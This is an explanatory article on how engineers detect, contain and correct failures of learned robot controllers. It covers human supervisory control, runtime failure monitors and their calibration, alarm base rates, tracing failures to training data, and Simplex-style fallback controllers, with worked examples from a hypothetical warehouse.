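# Correcting learned controllers after failures: monitoring, retraining, removal and the acceptance of error

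## What does it mean to correct a learned controller in service?

A learned controller is a program that turns sensor readings into actions. Its developers train it on data or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Robotics researchers usually call it a policy. Learned controllers drive cars, move robot arms and run industrial plant. Like all controllers, they sometimes fail, which means that the machine misses its task or breaks a safety requirement during an episode, such as one drive or one attempt to pick up a box. Correcting a controller in service covers everything people do about such failures once the machine is at work. They stop the machine, work out what went wrong, change the software, check the change, and sometimes remove the controller.

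In a hypothetical warehouse, robot arms lift items out of bins and place them in shipping boxes, and a learned controller moves every arm. Together the arms make 10,000 picks a day and fail in 100 of them: they drop an item, crush a carton or pick the wrong item. These numbers are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The control loop, hand-written and learned

A controller works in a loop. In a robot that picks objects from a bin, a camera takes a picture, the controller computes from it where the gripper should go, motors move the gripper, and the next picture shows the result, including anything the gripper knocked over. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call this cycle See-Think-Act in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, and stress that a robot's actions shape what its sensors pick up next. A botched grasp therefore rearranges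 the bin for the next attempt, whereas a program that labels photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next photograph.

In practice the loop is several loops running at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, a planner produces a new path about 10 times a second, and a flight controller makes about 200 updates a second to keep the drone on that path. A person who needs two seconds to see a problem and press a button therefore acts about 20 plans and 400 flight-control updates late. People can change such a machine's course, stop it, or change its program, but they don't correct each action.

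How they change the program depends on who or what produced it. Suppose the warehouse arms drop heavy boxes, and an engineer wrote their controller by hand. A rule in the code starts the lift once the suction in the gripper reaches a certain level, and that level is too low for heavy boxes. The engineer finds the rule, raises the level, and can list the other situations in which the rule applies. Finding the rule can be harder than this, since a fault in a large hand-written program can go unnoticed for years, but the engineer can look for a specific line.

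Now suppose the controller is a neural network, as most learned controllers for robot arms are today. Training sets its millions of numerical parameters (billions, in the largest models), and a great many of them contribute to every pick. No parameter holds the suction level for heavy boxes, so engineers can't fix the failure by raising one number. They have to retrain the network, changing its parameters with new data such as recordings of the failures and of how people corrected them. But the same parameters also produce the picks of light boxes, which were going well. When a change causes a new failure in a situation the controller used to handle, engineers call it a regression, and with a neural network it is hard to predict where one will occur.

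Agia (2026) argues in the Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that this opacity makes it extremely difficult to understand why a policy succeeded or failed, which hampers diagnosis, debugging and the choice of what to train on next. But opacity is a matter of degree, and a good part of the thesis presents a method for tracing failures back to the training demonstrations that influenced them.

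Most working systems also combine learned and hand-designed parts. Gammelli and colleagues describe a range from hand-designed pipelines to networks that go straight from sensor data to motion, and they note that combining the two is often valuable in practice. The warehouse's engineers can therefore also leave the network unchanged and write an ordinary rule around it, such as one that sends any box above a certain weight to a human packer.

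### Why failures appear after release

Makers test their controllers before release, but failures still appear afterwards, partly because controllers handle far more cases in service than in testing. Suppose one awkward item, a loosely tied bag of marbles, comes up once in 10,000 picks. A trial of 1,000 picks before release has about a 90% chance of missing it. In service, the arms will encounter it about once a day.

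Collecting more training data helps with this, but Agia doubts it can ever be enough. He argues that everyday surroundings vary without limit and keep changing, so a deployed policy will eventually reach a situation it handles badly, however large its training set. He supports this claim by argument rather than measurement, but the sensitivities he lists make it plausible. The most capable current policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their performance can suffer from changes in an object's shape, position or appearance, in the lighting, and in the wording of the instruction. Engineers often cannot tell from outside how well the training data covered a situation, so a policy can fail abruptly after a change that nobody thought worth noting.

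A robot's hardware can also change in service, as when rubber wears down or somebody bumps a camera in a warehouse. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) reports laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately altered a robot's hardware at test time, for example by biasing its actuators, the parts that produce its motion. The policy then succeeded less often. When the researchers retrained it with new data collected on the altered hardware, it still underperformed on most of the tasks. Their own method, which infers the alteration from the robot's failed attempts, did better but did not fully restore performance. On a delicate task, inserting a tube, the original policy had succeeded 75 percent of the time on unaltered hardware. With the new method, success on altered hardware recovered to 20–25 percent after a single trial and to 50 percent when the method combined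 up to six trials.

The control loop also creates unfamiliar situations. If a gripper lands a centimetre off and pushes the item against the wall of the bin, the next picture shows an arrangement that appears nowhere in the training data, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Researchers call this compounding error.

### The people around the loop

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what is left for people to do when a computer runs the control loop, decades before anyone put a neural network in charge of a robot arm. He called the human job supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) divides it into six steps: the supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it as it carries out the task, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes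 (in an emergency, to take manual control or to reprogram it), and learns from the accumulated experience. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of an expert workshop that Sheridan chaired, lists five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. *Automation* (Sheridan, undated), a short essay, has six, with diagnosing a problem as a separate step between monitoring and intervening.

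Sheridan and Hennessy apply the scheme to systems ranging from simple ones, such as lifts, to nuclear power stations. In the lift example, an operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing.

Two of Sheridan's terms, "teach" and "reprogram", have since changed in meaning. By "teach" he meant giving commands, but people teach a learned controller mostly by giving it examples, and what it will learn from them is uncertain until somebody tests it. "Reprogram" has changed more. Sheridan pictured the machines at the bottom of the hierarchy as closely watched and frequently reprogrammed robots, and he made reprogramming one of the supervisor's duties. In the invented warehouse, the person watching the arms can stop one in a second but cannot reprogram a network on the spot. The work of Sheridan's one supervisor is therefore now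 divided among several people, who act at very different speeds.

Sheridan and Hennessy drew three feedback loops through the supervisor's five steps. The fastest stays inside monitoring, where the supervisor makes small adjustments. A slower one leads from intervening back to instructing, and the slowest leads from learning back to planning. The loops match the jobs involved in correcting a learned controller today only roughly, but well enough to sort them.

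- The operator acts within seconds. He or she stands near the arms, or sits behind the wheel of a test car, and takes over or overrides the controller's actions. That is an intervention.
- The remote helper usually has a little longer. Remote assistance is advice to a driverless vehicle from a person elsewhere, who does not steer it. A car has stopped behind a badly parked van, say; the helper looks through its cameras and marks a way round, and the car's own software does the driving. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms this is instructing.
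- The engineer changes the software over days or months, working from recordings of what went wrong.

An operator who intervenes saves one pick but doesn't change the controller's parameters, so even a fleet with excellent operators can have a controller that never improves. For example, if an operator catches a slipping carton on Monday and no record of it reaches an engineer, the same kind of carton will slip on Tuesday.

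A further pair of terms describes how much the machine does before a person has a say. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to start or approve each action. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead by itself while a person watches. *Trusted Autonomy*, an article in a magazine of the engineering society IEEE, describes the on-the-loop arrangement for robots: the robot receives information, evaluates it, decides and begins to act, and the supervisor can veto or stop the action. (Machine-learning researchers also say "human in the loop" when people help to build a model, for instance by labelling its training data, which is a different matter.)

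The warehouse shows why companies want to move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop. With a human in the loop, people would have to approve 10,000 picks a day, or one every 8.6 seconds around the clock. With a human on the loop, they would have to step in only 100 times a day, about once every 14 minutes. But they would have to notice the failures while 99 percent of picks go well, and people are not naturally good at that kind of watching.

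### The correction cycle

Correcting a learned controller in service means noticing the failure, limiting the harm, finding the cause, retraining or rewriting the controller, testing it, and then releasing the revised controller or removing it.

Failures are often hard to notice. A dropped box may trip a sensor at once, but a wrong item in a sealed parcel may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, which are separate programs that track a controller's behavior as it runs and raise an alarm when failure looks likely.

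The next step is to limit the harm, which cannot wait until the failure is explained. The warehouse can halt an arm. It can shrink the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which the controller is allowed to work, so that human packers handle glass jars for now. It can switch to a fallback controller, a simpler program that engineers understand better, or use a rollback, which returns the arms to an earlier version of the software. Some of these steps have to be automatic when speed matters. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronics trigger the first response to an extreme abnormality, such as inserting boron rods and injecting coolant. The human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening failures entirely.

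The right repair depends on the cause of the failure, and it is not always retraining. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates worn gripper pads, shifted cameras, new objects and the policy's own mistakes because each calls for a different remedy. It also warns that retraining on every deviation can hide wear in the machine. For example, if engineers retrain the warehouse arms to press harder whenever a pad slips, the arms drop fewer objects, so nobody replaces the pad and it keeps wearing. Replacing the pad would be cheaper and would put nothing else at risk.

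When the fault is in the controller, engineers retrain it or rewrite the hand-written code around it, and must then check whether the change helped. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) states that even with new training data, the retrained version may perform worse than the one in use. The system it describes therefore tests each candidate on the skills the retraining targeted, on overall task success, and on skills that earlier versions had already mastered, and only then adopts the candidate or keeps the current policy. These tests use up real tasks. If a bad candidate with a 2 percent failure rate ran all the warehouse arms for one day, it would cause 100 extra failed picks, compared with 10 if it ran a tenth of the arms.

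The release of a better policy is also the time to remove temporary workarounds. In the *Co-Evolving* system, a higher-level program called the orchestrator chooses between the learned policy and scripted motions and records what has worked. After repeated failed grasps, it may record a recommendation to use the script. Once a better policy is in place, the system checks whether such recommendations still apply. Warehouses need a similar check, or human packers will keep handling glass jars after the arms become able to do so.

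If no candidate is good enough, the controller leaves service, either for that task or permanently. Otherwise the cycle starts again. *F4R* (2026), a method for improving robots from their own failures, for example, tests each updated policy on the earlier failures and on new configurations, then uses any remaining or new failures in the next round of training.

The arms keep picking during this work. If one round of the cycle takes 30 days and nobody limits the harm in the meantime, the hypothetical warehouse will have 3,000 failed picks before the first repair.

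## How do engineers notice a failure and trace its cause?

Engineers can tell that a warehouse arm has dropped a box because the pressure in its suction cup changes, but when the arm packs the wrong shampoo, every sensor reading looks like that of a good pick.

A hand-written check can deal with the dropped box. But Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, notes that runtime monitors working from a written safety specification may not recognise anything outside it. People then have to extend the specification whenever a new kind of failure turns up.

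A learned robot arm can fail in many ways, even on one task. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw at least six when a single controller tried to put a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, came to rest on the peg at three different tilts, or never left the table. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. This avoids having to collect recordings of failures first, which is slow and can damage the robot.

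### What the monitors measure

FAIL-Detect's best version measures how unfamiliar the controller's input is. Xu and colleagues train a second network on the observations (camera features and joint positions) from the successful demonstrations used to train the controller. This network learns to map the observations to points that follow a known bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. An unfamiliar observation lands much farther from the centre of the distribution than a familiar one, and the squared distance is the score.

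A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms, because a controller may still succeed on them. Agia tested such a monitor on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. It compared the controller's internal image features with those from earlier successes. When the box had unusual dimensions, the monitor caught every failure but also raised an alarm in every successful run.

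Agia's own method, STAC (short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency), compares the controller's successive plans instead. Many current controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a controller plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. When a run is going well, these overlapping parts should roughly agree. A controller may go round an obstacle on the left or on the right, but it should not keep switching between the two.

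Each time the controller plans, STAC draws a batch of possible plans and measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the moments both cover. It uses batches because these controllers choose partly at random, so two single plans may pass the obstacle on different sides even when both are fine. STAC adds up the distances as the run goes on and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

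A controller can also fail without acting erratically, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place or standing still. For these cases Agia adds a progress monitor, a vision-language model that receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure". The monitor needs the video, because in the box-closing task the same model labelled every successful run a failure when it was given only a single image. It is also slow. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in most of these tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, though a newer model may well be quicker. Agia argues that the delay is acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency, and STAC detects the jerking that may be one. He calls the combination of STAC and the progress monitor Sentinel.

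Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that STAC can wrongly flag a controller as confused when it is settling on one of several good options, because its plans shift then too. Their monitor, FIPER, measures how scattered the possible plans are at one moment. Suppose an arm could pick up any of three blocks. Sampled plans that spread all over the table probably mean the controller is confused, but three tight clusters do not, even if the clusters are far apart. FIPER also measures how unfamiliar the input is. It adds up each measure over a short recent window and raises an alarm only when both totals are high.

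Engineers can also train several copies of a controller and measure how much the copies disagree. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) do this for large controllers that handle many tasks in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They consider unfamiliar input alone an unreliable sign of failure in such controllers, and report overall accuracy 8 percentage points above that of existing methods.

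### How often they are right, and how early

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as passing a hammer between two arms, and on two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They also changed the conditions by raising a simulated camera 10 centimetres mid-run, crumpling the towel to be folded and laying a blue spatula beside it, or replacing the white and gray wiping towels used in training with a green one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robots, compared with 50 percent for coin-flipping. Those averages use the best of several candidate scores in each setting, so an engineer who must pick one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

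FIPER's five tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into position, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. Agia also used the T-shaped object and the chair, and added two simulated tasks for a pair of mobile robots. The table gives the main rates.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time to alarm |
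|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC (Agia) | closing a box, simulated | 99% | 6% | 7 s with usual boxes, 15 s with unusual ones |
| Sentinel (Agia) | closing a box, simulated | 100% | 13% | 5 s and 14 s |
| Sentinel (Agia) | pushing a chair, real | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 s |
| FIPER, most sensitive threshold (Römer and colleagues) | five tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the longest permitted run |
| FIPER, stricter threshold (Römer and colleagues) | five tasks | 72% | 16% | 47% of the longest permitted run |

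These times count from the start of the run, so they don't show how many seconds an operator has to press stop before something breaks. Agia says that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur and does not predict them.

The box-closing row also overstates STAC's general performance, because most failures in that test were erratic, the kind STAC is meant to catch. On runs that mostly failed through lack of progress, STAC caught 44 percent of failures. Adding the progress monitor raised this to 93 percent, and the share of successful runs wrongly flagged as failures rose by 7 percent.

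The rates depend heavily on who runs the comparison. In Agia's tests, STAC scored above 90 percent balanced accuracy on pushing the T-shaped object. Römer and colleagues used his data for the same task but set their own thresholds and windows, and got 71 percent for both STAC and FIPER. In the simulated tasks of Xu and colleagues, STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have ended. Successful runs of the nut task took about 151 time steps on average, and STAC's alarm came after 352. FIPER's developers attribute this to the use of a running total, which grows with time. Because failed runs last longer, they say, the monitor is partly measuring how long the run has taken. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a threshold that varied over the run, the alarm in the nut task came after 119 steps. All these groups were comparing their own method with somebody else's, so I would not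 give much weight to a lead of a few points.

All these monitors also tend to miss failures like the wrong shampoo. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) point out in *Robot-WATCHDOG* that a robot can take the wrong object, do things in the wrong order or put an item in the wrong place with entirely normal movements and hardly any change in the picture. Their monitor tracks each object by name and compares its path, and its position relative to the other objects, with expert demonstrations. They tested it on tasks such as setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two datasets, against 0.22 and 0.33 for the best competing method, though they did not compare it with STAC or FIPER. The method needs distinct, rigid objects, and they left out tasks with cloth or liquids.

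### Setting the threshold

Each of these monitors produces a number, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning. They usually do this with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from successful runs alone.

1. Engineers record 99 successful picks and compute the monitor's score at every moment of each.
2. For each pick they keep only the highest score it reached.
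3. They sort the 99 maxima from low to high and, for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, take the 95th as the threshold.

If the next successful pick comes from the same conditions as the 99, its maximum score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around theirs, whether below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Five of those gaps lie above the 95th value, so a successful pick has a 5 percent chance of setting off the alarm at some point during the pick. Using the maximum makes this rate apply to the whole pick, because a run whose highest score stays below the threshold never crosses it.

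In general, with M successful runs and a permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the maximum with rank (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting up from the lowest. A lower rate therefore requires more runs. With 19 runs and a 5 percent rate, the threshold is the 19th maximum, which is the highest. With 10 runs, the same rate would require an 11th maximum, which doesn't exist. The lowest rate that 10 runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Both Agia and the FIPER team had 10 successful runs for their real-robot tasks.

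The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of 99 picks the engineers might have recorded. For one particular set, the true rate will usually be between 2 and 10 percent.

A single threshold for the whole run is poorly suited to scores that naturally rise and fall, for example because every grasp looks a little unusual at the moment of contact. Xu and colleagues therefore compute a band that follows the scores over time. They use some of the successful runs to calculate the average score at each moment, and the rest to measure how far a successful run strays from that average. The same kind of bound holds for the band.

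The bound does not limit missed failures. The threshold is calculated only from successful runs, so it would be the same even if every failure scored lower than every success. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy the bound, because its false-alarm rate is zero. Agia acknowledges this and notes that guaranteeing detection would also require recordings of failures.

The bound can also fail when conditions change. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on ordinary runs of the real towel and spill tasks and then changed the starting conditions, most of the scores they tried performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. In simulation, however, the band held up well after the camera moved. Recalibrating on successes from the new setting helped on the real robots, but that requires successful runs in the setting where the controller has started to struggle. The researchers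 add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jittery and perhaps deserved an alarm.

FIPER's best-known figure, 91 percent of failures caught, comes from a simpler threshold that carries no guarantee. With the conformal thresholds, it caught 72 or 59 percent of failures and flagged 16 or 13 percent of successes, although the target false-alarm rates were between 1 and 10 percent. The tests included conditions that the researchers had deliberately altered, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. The researchers had also reused the calibration runs to train part of the monitor, which violates an assumption of the proof.

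### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the warehouse has a monitor that catches 90 percent of failures and flags 5 percent of successes, which would be a good result by the standards above. Of the 10,000 daily picks, 100 fail and 9,900 succeed. The monitor raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15 percent of its 585 daily alarms are real. It misses the other 10 failures.

The share of real alarms is low because failures are rare. Agia's chair test had ten failures and ten successes, and Sentinel raised ten true alarms and one false one, so 91 percent of its alarms were real. At the same detection and false-alarm rates in the warehouse, it would raise 100 true alarms and 990 false ones, and only 9 percent would be real. Papers usually test monitors on runs that fail far more often than a working system does, so readers have to redo this calculation with the failure rate of their own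 machines.

The 585 alarms come about once every two and a half minutes. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, that takes almost five hours a day. Alarms also disrupt the controller's work, slightly if they trigger a brief pause and a second look with the camera, and more if they trigger a switch to the slower fallback controller.

Engineers can raise the monitor's alarm threshold. If that cut the flagged successes to 1 percent and the detected failures to 70 percent, 70 of 169 alarms would be real, about 41 percent, but the monitor would miss 30 failures. Improving the controller lowers the share of alarms that are real. If retraining cut the failures to 10 a day and the monitor's rates stayed the same as at the original threshold, it would raise 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent would be real.

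### Noticing failures across a fleet

A runtime monitor checks one pick at a time, but some faults show up only across many picks. Companies therefore keep logs of camera images, the controller's plans, the software version in use, and the times of monitor alarms and human interventions. Engineers then look for changes in how often the alarms and interventions occur.

Random variation limits how small a change engineers can detect. If they expect 100 failures a day, the count will typically vary by about 10 in either direction, so 135 failures in one day is a clear signal but 105 is not. Engineers can still detect a lasting rise from 100 to 105 by keeping a running total of the excess. After 36 days, the total would be about 180 failures above expectation, while chance alone would typically shift it by about 60.

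Engineers can often notice a failure sooner by splitting the data, for example by item. Suppose one brand changes its packaging, and failures on that item rise from 1 in 100 picks to 10 in 100. If the arms handle the item 100 times a day, the warehouse total rises by only 9, which is too few to notice, but the increase from 1 to 10 is obvious in the item's own record. Engineers also need to know the exposure, meaning how often the arms met the situation, because 10 failures in 1,000 picks would match the item's old failure rate. And if they check 1,000 items every day with a test that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, they'll get about one false alarm a day.

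All of this assumes that the log records which picks failed, but it doesn't record the wrong shampoo as a failure. Packers can catch such errors by opening parcels at random. If 20 of each day's 10,000 parcels contain a wrong item and packers check 200 a day, they will find one about every two and a half days. That is slow, but random checks are also the only way in this warehouse to estimate how many failures the monitor misses, which conformal calibration does not determine.

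Customers also report wrong items. Their complaints arrive days late, and many people never complain, so the number of complaints understates the number of wrong items. It can also rise just because complaining has become easier. But customers can see what is in the parcel. Similarly, other drivers, the police and the owners of cameras that record violations around school buses can see what a driverless car passes. If the car's software mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked lorry, the car's log will show an uneventful drive past a lorry, so somebody who doesn't depend on that software has to report the mistake.

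### Tracing the cause

Once engineers know of a failure, they usually start with the recording, and monitor scores can help them find where in it to look. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the score often jumped when something visibly went wrong, such as the gripper losing the nut or the hammer slipping between the two arms. The researchers suggest examining the stretch of recording around each alarm.

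In a log replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data back into the controller and look at what it computes, changing one thing at a time. If a robot dropped a box and they suspect that somebody had bumped its camera, they can shift the recorded pictures back by the suspected amount and see whether the planned grasp moves to the right spot. If it does, the camera needs adjusting and the network can stay as it is. If the original plan was already right, a worn gripper pad is a more likely cause. Because many controllers choose partly at random, engineers have to repeat each replay many times or record the random numbers too.

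Replaying a recording to a revised controller is accurate only until the controller acts differently from the original. If it moves the gripper two centimetres further left, the next recorded image still shows the gripper in its old position, along with anything it knocked over there. From that point, engineers need a simulator to compute what the cameras would have recorded, and the results are only as accurate as the simulator's physics.

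If replay shows that the controller planned a bad grasp, engineers will want to know which training examples led it to do so. Influence functions help answer this by estimating how a model would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. CUPID, a method in Agia's thesis, uses them to estimate how each whole demonstration affects a robot's success rate.

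The starting point is a formula for the influence of a demonstration ξ on J, the controller's expected result:

$$\Psi(\xi) = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the training error on ξ, gives the direction in which this demonstration pulls the parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, measures how firmly all the demonstrations hold the parameters in place. The first factor describes how the expected result changes when the parameters move. A positive Ψ means giving the demonstration more weight should make the robot succeed more often.

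Nobody can compute the first factor directly, because it depends on how boxes and grippers behave. Agia instead estimates it from recorded runs. For every action in a run, the method estimates how much the demonstration made that action more likely. It adds up these effects over the run, multiplies the sum by +1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, and averages the results over all the runs. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a negative value.

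Suppose 20 of the warehouse's 500 demonstrations come from a worker who lifted boxes by the flap. The flap held every time, so all 20 count as successes and no filter for failed demonstrations would remove them. But if the arms now tear the flaps off heavy boxes, those 20 should appear near the bottom of the ranking. Engineers can check them, remove them and retrain. Agia reports that choosing demonstrations this way improved controllers trained on data of mixed quality, even with a fraction of the data. Some common rules of thumb for judging demonstrations did worse than picking them at random.

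The ranking is an estimate. The formula describes a very small change in the weight of one demonstration, whereas engineers remove many at once. It also assumes that training has settled at a proper minimum, which isn't guaranteed for large networks, and Agia uses a further approximation of H to keep the computation feasible. The method ranks the demonstrations even when something else caused the failure, such as a worn gripper pad, so it makes sense to rule out hardware faults first.

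Searching the training data for the cause also helps little when the necessary demonstrations were never recorded. If the arms fail on the bag of marbles because no demonstration contains anything like it, there is no faulty demonstration to find. Disagreement between copies of a controller is more useful here, because the copies tend to differ where they learned little from training. Römer and colleagues (2026) used this disagreement to decide which tasks and starting positions people should demonstrate next. Across three real tasks, average success after retraining rose from 39 to 47 percent with the same number of demonstrations.

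## What limits the harm while a controller is failing?

Engineers may need days to trace a failure and weeks to retrain the network, but a mobile robot heading for a shelf will hit it within seconds. The usual safeguard is a fallback controller and a rule for switching to it.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, summarizes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

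In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first. The software around it lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the list is out of order or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts it, so the final result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

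A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no quick way to tell whether a command is right. Simplex instead checks where the command would lead. At every time step:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying it out.
3. If the fallback controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the command goes to the motors, even if it is a poor one.
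4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can still rescue the machine. A Simplex monitor checks how close the machine is to the edge of this region, whereas the monitors that engineers calibrate on successful runs estimate whether the learned controller is failing. A Simplex monitor can therefore leave a badly failing controller in charge as long as the fallback could still take over safely, and it switches to the fallback even when the controller is working well if the machine gets too close to the edge.

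Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two controllers. Boeing wrote sophisticated software for the normal controller and based the second on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the older control laws can handle. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work in critical systems, reports that researchers have since applied this two-controller pattern to other aerospace flight control and spacecraft.

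The untrusted part can also be a person. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

Simplex works only if faults in the complex software cannot damage the fallback and the fallback always runs on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, addressed both conditions by running two isolated virtual machines on one chip. In their first experiment, a neural network ran in one machine under Linux. The monitor and the fallback ran in the other, under an operating system with predictable timing, and only that machine could access the sensors and motor. The monitor also checked that the network's output arrived on time.

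### Where to put the switch

Braking is the simplest fallback. A vehicle with speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If it also takes a time t to react, the total distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds. It covers 0.4 m before the brakes act and 2 m while braking, so the monitor must switch before an obstacle is within 2.4 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot travels another 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch at about 2.6 m.

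These distances depend heavily on the assumptions. At 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.7 m to stop. At 2 m/s on a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 4.4 m, and a monitor that still uses 2.4 m will switch too late. If a worker walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s while it is moving at 2 m/s on a dry floor, the worker covers 3.3 m in the 2.2 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the monitor has to switch when they are 5.7 m apart. A robot whose sensors reach only 2 m has to stay below about 1.8 m/s, even on a dry floor with nobody moving, to be able to stop for an obstacle that has just come into range.

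Some machines cannot brake their way to safety. Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a motor-driven arm, and if the motor stops, the pendulum falls. Its state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The researchers approximated the recoverable region by an ellipsoid, the set of states for which

$$x^{\top} P x < 1$$

where the matrix P fixes the ellipsoid's size and shape. The value on the left is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and rises to 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. There the monitor switches to a simple hand-designed controller. It returns control to the neural network only when the value has fallen below 0.1, because rapid switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable.

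In a recorded test, the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push. The network drove it towards a fall, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which restored its balance. To save computing time, their monitor checked the pendulum's present state instead of its predicted one. The checks were 2 milliseconds apart, and in that interval a single bad command could in principle move the pendulum too far for the fallback to recover it. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen and considered their ellipsoid very cautious, but they advise designers to allow for it.

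However, a Simplex system can give the learned controller only as much freedom as the certified region of its fallback allows, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. If engineers can prove only that the warehouse robot stops within 4 m, it will brake for many obstacles that it could have approached safely. Jäger and colleagues widen the region by providing several fallback controllers and switching among them.

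### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stays off until a person re-enables it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains the network while the fallback controller runs, then automatically returns control to the network.

During that time the network continues to propose commands, but they do not reach the motors. A simulation computes where each command would have led. Commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region receive a large penalty, and the others receive a score for progress on the task. The training algorithm uses both to adjust the network.

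The penalty mattered a great deal. In a preliminary experiment with a simulated pendulum, the researchers replaced every unrecoverable command with a safe one from the fallback and trained the network on the replacement. All 1,000 test runs of the resulting networks ended in an unrecoverable command. Networks trained on their own bad commands, with penalties, produced none. This is probably because a network trained only on the replacements gets no evidence that its own commands were bad.

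The main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback took over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle, and the network got control back once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave time for about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting positions, ending any run in which it would have needed the fallback.

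| Updates in service | Runs that needed the fallback | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The network became safer from the start, but at first it ran out of time more often. Continuing ordinary training for 3 million more samples helped less than the 71,000 updates. That fits the researchers' argument that retraining in service focuses on situations the machine actually meets.

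They also tested a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. They deliberately under-trained its network to leave plenty to correct. The system reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

Limiting harm is harder on real machines. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, and the rover drove in the same simulation that scored its commands. On a wet warehouse floor, a simulation that assumes a dry one would give a good score to a command that makes the machine skid.

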